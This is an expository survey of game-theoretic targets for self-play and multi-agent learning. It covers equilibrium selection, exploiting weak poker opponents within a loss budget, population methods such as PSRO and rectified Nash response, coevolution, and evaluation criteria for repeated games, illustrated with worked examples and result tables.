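Correlated equilibria do not solve the selection problem. A game usually has infinitely many of them, and the players must agree on one before they start. Marris and colleagues therefore say that in games with several players or general payoffs, an individual player cannot directly use either Nash or correlated equilibria to decide what to do.

One proposed rule always selects a single distribution by choosing the equilibrium whose squared probabilities have the smallest sum, which spreads the probability as evenly as possible. In the odd-one-out game, this rule selects random play by all three players. Players who follow it would be compatible with each other, unlike the policies from the two training runs. But a player who follows it still loses 1 on average to two opponents who always pick 1. Choosing the equilibrium with the highest total payoff would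 not help here, because the total is always zero.

The players also need the device during play, or some other signal they can all observe. Suppose the two drivers learn the traffic-light solution but meet at a junction without a light. Each knows only that it should go half the time, so they crash in a quarter of their meetings and earn −2.25 on average. Either driver would do better by always waiting. In self-play, the shared history of training can coordinate the players as the traffic light does, since each learner adapts to what the others have just done, but an agent doesn't share that history with new partners it meets after training.

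## Other targets proposed for self-play

A policy with zero exploitability is safe in a two-player zero-sum game, but it may win very little. Some researchers therefore aim for a program that beats the opponents it is likely to meet, a varied population of programs, or good average results against everybody. In games with shared interests, they may want an efficient or fair outcome.

### Winning more from weak opponents

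Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The uniform mix earns 0 against this opponent, while always playing paper earns 1/4. But a player who always plays paper loses 1 per round if the opponent switches to scissors.

One compromise is to play paper with probability w and the uniform mix otherwise. This earns w/4 against the weak opponent and loses w against scissors. If the opponent switches to scissors with probability c, the average gain is positive when c is below 1/5. The gain is proportional to w, so in that case a player who cares only about the average should choose w = 1. A compromise makes sense only for a player who wants to limit the possible loss.

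Scissors is the worst move against this opponent, so a better compromise for that purpose is to leave rock at 1/3 and move probability from scissors to paper. In the table, this earns twice as much as the simple mixture for the same risk.

| Policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Earns against the weak opponent | Most it can lose per round |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 |
| Simple mixture with w = 1/3: (2/9, 5/9, 2/9) | 1/12 | 1/3 |
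| Less scissors, more paper: (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Always paper: (0, 1, 0) | 1/4 | 1 |

A poker player has to discover an opponent's weakness before exploiting it. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) train a program to find such weaknesses during play. Programs that approximate an equilibrium usually treat each hand separately, but this one also receives a record of all its earlier hands against the same opponent. One transformer (a neural network for sequences) summarises each past hand, and another combines the summaries. Separate networks, adapted from the earlier self-play program AlphaHoldem, process the current hand.

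The program trains with PPO against its best past versions, a wider sample of past versions, and a fixed set of weak hand-written players, including one that almost always raises and another that almost always folds. The loss contains no term for exploitability.

Murgoci and colleagues tested the program in Kuhn and Leduc poker, against the weak players from training and against new ones. They also tested it with the record of past hands hidden, to measure how much the record helps. The table gives average winnings per hand over eight training runs. The last column gives the most that anyone could win from each opponent, averaged across opponents.

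| Game and opponents | Nash policy | Program, record hidden | Program, with record | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, players from training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new players | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Leduc, players from training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new players | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

The paper gives some of these figures in chips and others in big blinds, apparently meaning the same unit. In Leduc, the record of past hands doubled the program's winnings, and it helped about as much against new players as against familiar ones. But the new players were variations on the same styles, so this is a fairly weak test of generalisation.

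Murgoci and colleagues checked whether the program had become weak itself by playing it against a Nash policy, and in Leduc poker it came close to breaking even. This test is too easy, since always playing rock would also break even against a Nash policy in rock-paper-scissors. Similarly, in their own Kuhn poker results, the Nash policy wins exactly nothing on average from two of the weak players, although a best response would win 0.25 per hand from either.

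The program's use of its memory also creates a new risk. An opponent could play badly until the program moves away from equilibrium, then exploit its new strategy. The tests provide little evidence about this risk because all but one of the weak players in them keep the same style throughout.

### Exploiting within a loss budget

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, describe a method that limits the loss even against an opponent who sets such a trap. The program starts with an equilibrium policy and repeats these steps as it plays:

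1. Count how often the opponent takes each action in groups of similar situations.
2. Look for actions whose frequency differs from the equilibrium by more than 0.1, even after allowing for sampling error. The statistical test remains valid however often the program checks, and the total chance of a false alarm against a fixed opponent is at most 5%.
3. Build a model of the opponent that contains only these deviations, each at the smallest size consistent with the data.
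4. Compute a restricted response. This is the best policy if the opponent must follow the model with weight p and can do anything with the remaining weight.
5. Calculate exactly how much a best response could win from this policy beyond the value of the game. If the amount is within a fixed budget, play the policy. Otherwise, try a smaller p.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, a program with a perfect model of the weak opponent would play the uniform mix if p is below 2/3, and always play paper if p is above 8/9. For p between these values, its restricted response is (1/3, 2/3, 0), the better compromise from the table above.

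The guarantee comes from step 5, which doesn't use the model. A wrong model can reduce the program's winnings, but it can't raise the expected loss above the budget, even if the opponent knows the policy and adapts to it.

Li and Huang tested the method in Leduc poker on 24 scripted opponents, with 800 hands per match and a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. The table shows the average gain over the value of the game, measured near the end of the match. Exploitability here refers to a single policy.

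| Method | Gain per hand | Highest exploitability of any policy played |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best response to the true opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Full best response to the model, but only after test bets have made money | 0.034 | no limit set |
| Best response to the model in half of the hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, p always 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Restricted response, p chosen by the budget | 0.209 | 0.150 |

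Playing a best response in half of the hands, which corresponds to the simple mixture in rock-paper-scissors, earned slightly more than the budgeted method but was almost 14 times as exploitable. Most of the improvement comes from the restricted response, since a constant p of 0.5 did nearly as well as the budgeted method. But nobody could have known in advance that 0.5 was safe, and on a subset of six opponents, a constant p of 0.7 reached an exploitability of 0.248.

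Li and Huang also tested their program against the trap, in which an opponent shows a clear weakness and then switches to a best response. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand overall, compared with 1.25 for a version without a budget.

Because it plays this safely, the program won only about 18% of what an exact best response would have won, and it profited from only 13 of the 24 opponents. Small deviations spread over many situations are hard to confirm. Li and Huang estimate that detecting a typical one takes about 1,000 observations, while 800 hands supply only tens of observations per group. In a separate test on 12 opponents with such deviations, the program found something to exploit in one after 800 hands and in seven after 5,000.

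A program can also win less from opponents that have trained towards equilibrium. Against 12 such opponents in Liar's Dice, the program gained an average of 0.0065 per game.

The method depends on computing an exact best response, which takes a few milliseconds in Leduc but is impossible in no-limit hold'em. A learned opponent can't replace this computation because the opponent's winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability, and a loss limit requires an upper bound. The method also needs an equilibrium policy to start from and to return to when it finds no weakness. The program maximises its payoff against the modelled opponent and uses exploitability to select which policies it may play.

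### Ratings and cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues object to equilibrium for a different reason. A game with cycles may have no best policy, so it is unclear what a single learner should aim for. They propose training a population that covers all the useful ways of playing.

Their argument starts from the split into a transitive and a cyclic part that the first section mentioned. Let φ(a, b) be the result of policy a against policy b, so that φ(b, a) = −φ(a, b). Give each policy a rating f(a), its average result against all policies. Then

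φ(a, b) = [f(a) − f(b)] + c(a, b).

The difference in ratings is the transitive part. The remainder c is cyclic, meaning that every policy's results in it average to zero, so a policy that gains against some policies must lose against others.

The three-move game from the double oracle section is a good example. The ratings of its moves are −1/3, −1/3 and 2/3.

| Match | Result | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
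|---|---|---|---|
| Move 2 against move 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Move 3 against move 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Move 1 against move 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The cyclic part is exactly rock-paper-scissors, and the transitive part is a one-point advantage for move 3.

The ratings depend on which policies we average over. If we add a second copy of move 1, move 2's rating rises above move 1's, although no result has changed. An equilibrium does not have this problem, because splitting a move's probability between identical copies does not change any player's expected payoff.

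### Growing a population

To compare two populations, Balduzzi and colleagues therefore use an equilibrium instead of ratings. They define the population performance of P relative to Q as the value of a game in which player 1 must mix policies from population P and player 2 from population Q. For example, {rock, paper, scissors} has a performance of 1/3 relative to {rock, paper}, because playing paper with probability 2/3 and scissors with probability 1/3 wins 1/3 on average against either move.

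Adding a policy to P never lowers P's performance against any Q, so performance measures progress even in a game with many cycles. In a symmetric game, if Q contains every possible policy, P's performance is the negative of its population exploitability. In practice, Balduzzi and colleagues measure trained populations against one another, which is a less demanding test.

Some researchers argue that finding the equilibrium is necessary but not sufficient for mastering a game. If a game has an added move that always forces a draw, playing that move is an equilibrium policy with zero exploitability, even for a player who knows nothing else about the game. This is a good objection to treating low exploitability as a measure of skill, but forcing a draw is enough if the aim is only to avoid losing to an unknown opponent.

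PSRO with the meta-equilibrium stops adding policies once a mixture of the stored ones is an equilibrium of the full game. Rectified Nash response, an alternative that Balduzzi and colleagues propose, can continue adding them. It also computes an equilibrium of the meta-game, but then trains a successor to every policy with positive weight. Each successor trains only against the policies that its predecessor beats or draws with, weighted by their equilibrium probabilities. The idea is to build on each policy's strengths and ignore its weaknesses.

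Ignoring weaknesses makes sense for a population of policies, even though it sounds like bad advice for a single player. If rock trains against paper, which beats it, it becomes more like scissors, and the three policies drift towards each other. If it trains against scissors, which it beats, it becomes a better version of rock.

Balduzzi and colleagues show that this procedure increases what they call effective diversity,

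sum over i and j of p_i p_j max(φ(i, j), 0),

where p is the equilibrium of the meta-game. It measures how much the policies in the equilibrium beat each other by. For rock-paper-scissors it is 1/3, and if one policy beats all the others it is 0.

Rectified Nash response outperformed plain self-play, PSRO with the meta-equilibrium and PSRO with equal weights in tests on two games, over a wide range of training budgets. Each method could call the training routine the same number of times. One game was Colonel Blotto, in which two players each divide 10 coins between three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. The other was differentiable Lotto, a similar game with continuous choices.

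Plain self-play came last, but this comparison used only its final policy. With all its past policies kept as a population, self-play still came last in Lotto, though by a smaller margin, and was slightly ahead of both versions of PSRO in Blotto. So part of its disadvantage came from discarding its earlier policies.

These results show which population beats the others, but not how well each would do against a best response. Blotto players have only 66 ways to divide their coins, so each population's exploitability would be easy to calculate exactly.

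The difference could matter because diversity and low exploitability can conflict. Suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move that beats each of the others, but only by 1/4 of a point. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose it. If rectified Nash response starts with rock, it adds paper and then scissors, since each beats the previous move by a full point. The meta-equilibrium then gives the three moves equal weight. Rock's successor trains against rock and scissors. Rock averages 1/2 against them and the fourth move averages 1/4, so the successor is another rock. The same happens with paper and scissors. The method never adds the fourth move, and exploitability stays at 1/4.

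Double oracle finds the fourth move as soon as it has the other three, because it trains each new policy against all the moves it already has. Adding the fourth move would reduce effective diversity from 1/3 to 0, so maximising diversity works against reaching the equilibrium.

### Self-play as an approximation

Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, treat self-play as a way to approximate a fixed target, the policy with the highest expected return averaged over all possible policies of the other players. Nobody can compute this average in a large game, so they assume that a small set of policies, built through self-play, can stand in for all of them.

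In their framework, a self-play method consists of a rule for deciding which policies to store and a rule for choosing opponents from them. Plain self-play stores only the latest policy. Other versions store every past policy and sample opponents from all of them or from the most recent half. PSRO also fits, using a meta-strategy to choose opponents.

The framework is useful for comparing methods, but the target has a serious problem in games with cycles. In a purely cyclic game, every policy by definition averages zero against all the others, so every policy meets the target. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock would be as good a solution as the uniform mix. In other games, the answer depends on how much weight each possible opponent gets, and an average over all policies would include many that play almost at random.

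Hernandez and colleagues tested several methods on rock-paper-scissors repeated ten times, where players remember the last three rounds. They saved 100 versions of each policy during training and played them against each other. With plain self-play, most versions beat the one just before them but alternated between beating and losing to older ones. A learner trained against the recent half of its history beat those opponents but lost to older ones. Sampling opponents from the whole history worked best, and later versions beat most earlier ones. PSRO started well, but versions after the 37th lost to some from the 20th to the 26th.

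The ranking was different under population performance. All the methods ended up close together, and plain self-play did better than both PSRO and sampling from the whole history, which surprised Hernandez and colleagues. A learner that cycles through every style produces a varied population, even though each of its policies is easy to beat. Each result comes from a single training run, so the evidence is weak, but it shows that the choice of target can reverse a comparison.

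### Solution concepts in coevolution

Researchers in evolutionary computation had already run into this problem. In coevolution, programs compete with one another and the more successful ones reproduce, so, as in self-play, the standard of success changes as the programs improve. In *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution*, Ficici (2005) asks whether the reported solutions would keep getting better if such an algorithm regularly reported the best one it had found so far.

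Ficici shows that whether an algorithm guarantees steady improvement depends on its solution concept, the definition of a solution that it implements, whether or not its designer chose that definition deliberately. The conventional algorithm's solution concept does not guarantee steady improvement, and Ficici contrasts it with a game-theoretic one.

In a symmetric zero-sum game, if an algorithm keeps every policy it finds and reports an equilibrium over them, each reported policy at least ties with every earlier one. The new policy can still be more exploitable, because the equilibrium only accounts for the policies found so far. In the three-move game, the second policy that double oracle reports beats the first but is more exploitable.

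The reproduction rule also matters. Ficici, Melnik and Pollack (2005), in *A game-theoretic and dynamical-systems analysis of selection methods in coevolution*, study the standard model, in which programs reproduce in proportion to their scores. All of its attractors are Nash equilibria. A small change to the rule can break this. Suppose a population contains two types, and each does better than the other when it makes up less than half of the population, so that an equal split is an equilibrium. In every generation, the better-scoring half replaces the other half with copies of itself. If the first type starts at 40%, its share goes to 80%, 60%, 20% and back to 40%, and the population cycles forever.

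### What is multi-agent learning for?

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2007), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, made the same complaint about research on learning in games as a whole. They argue that researchers pursue several agendas without saying which, so their results are hard to evaluate and compare. For example, someone using fictitious play to compute an equilibrium should not judge it by the same standard as someone trying to win a tournament.

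Shoham and colleagues illustrate the limits of equilibrium with a rock-paper-scissors tournament held in Toronto in 2005, which had 495 entrants. The winner said that he had read his opponents' minds. They point out that an equilibrium player would not have won. This is very probably true, because a player who randomises has an even chance against every opponent, and so a chance of about 1 in 500 of winning a knockout tournament of that size. But someone would have won even if all 495 players had chosen at random, so the winner's account is weak evidence that anyone can read minds. A tournament with one prize is also not a two-player zero-sum game.

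Their other example concerns repeated play. Player 1 chooses up or down and player 2 chooses left or right, with these payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is always better for player 1 in a single round, so the only equilibrium is (down, left), with payoffs of 2 and 1. But if player 1 keeps playing up, a player 2 who adapts will learn to play right, and they will earn 3 and 2 instead. The exploitability of (up, right) is 1/2, because player 1 could gain 1 in any single round by switching to down. A method that minimises exploitability in the single-round game would lead the players away from the outcome they both prefer.

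Shoham and colleagues accept equilibrium in some cases. They expect two computer programs that play rock-paper-scissors for long enough to converge to it, and they consider approximate equilibria a valuable guide in poker. Stone (2007) replies in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question* that game theory is too narrow a frame for the whole field.

### Criteria for copies and strangers

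DiGiovanni and Zell collect the criteria that researchers use to judge learning algorithms in repeated games. Under these criteria, an algorithm should do well when playing with copies of itself and also cope with unfamiliar players.

| Criterion | Opponents | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Stage-game convergence | copies | The policies approach an equilibrium of the single-round game |
| Stage-game Pareto | copies | Earn at least as much as in the worst efficient equilibrium, where "efficient" means that no other profile is better for everyone |
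| Individual rational regret | copies | Average earnings approach a fair share |
| Targeted optimality | a chosen class | Earn nearly as much as a best response |
| Safety | anyone | Earn nearly as much as a player can guarantee |
| Learning equilibrium | users of other algorithms | Nobody gains by switching to a different learning algorithm |

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who always plays an equilibrium policy meets all of these criteria except targeted optimality. The policy guarantees the value of the game, which is the most that a player can guarantee. No profile is better for both players, because one player's gain is the other's loss, and the only fair division is the value of the game. No other algorithm can gain anything against the policy.

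Targeted optimality requires somebody to choose the opponents, as do AlphaExploitem's training and the average that Hernandez and colleagues maximise. An equilibrium requires no such choice, and its guarantee covers opponents that nobody thought of, which is a good reason to aim for one in two-player zero-sum games. Rudolph and colleagues likewise regard minimising exploitability as a sensible and tractable objective in these games. The case for tractability is weaker, since exact exploitability is infeasible to compute in the largest games.

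In general-sum games, the criteria can conflict. DiGiovanni and Zell use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and the other player 0. Suppose the opponent always copies the player's previous action. An algorithm that assumes the opponent never changes will defect and earn 1 per round, although cooperating would earn 3. The algorithm still meets the criterion of stage-game convergence, because defecting is the equilibrium of a single round.

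To divide payoffs fairly, some researchers use the egalitarian bargaining solution, which maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their guaranteed payoffs. Suppose two friends can each guarantee only 0 alone and must agree on one of the payoff pairs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 5). The solution is to choose (1, 0) with probability 5/6 and (0, 5) with probability 1/6, so each earns 5/6 on average. Unlike Nash equilibria, this solution gives every game a single pair of payoffs, so the players don't have to choose between several.

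It is difficult for an algorithm to reach such an outcome with copies of itself without becoming easy for other opponents to exploit. Most of the algorithms with guarantees for both first propose a joint solution, then adapt if the other player doesn't follow it. AWESOME, for example, plays a best response to opponents whose strategies never change and otherwise plays an equilibrium it computed in advance. It converges to equilibrium with its copies only if they all computed the same one.

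Foolproof Cooperative Learning aims for the egalitarian solution in symmetric games and punishes players who deviate, for just long enough to make deviating unprofitable. DiGiovanni and Zell warn that two copies aiming for different cooperative solutions may each mistake the other's play for deviation and keep punishing each other.
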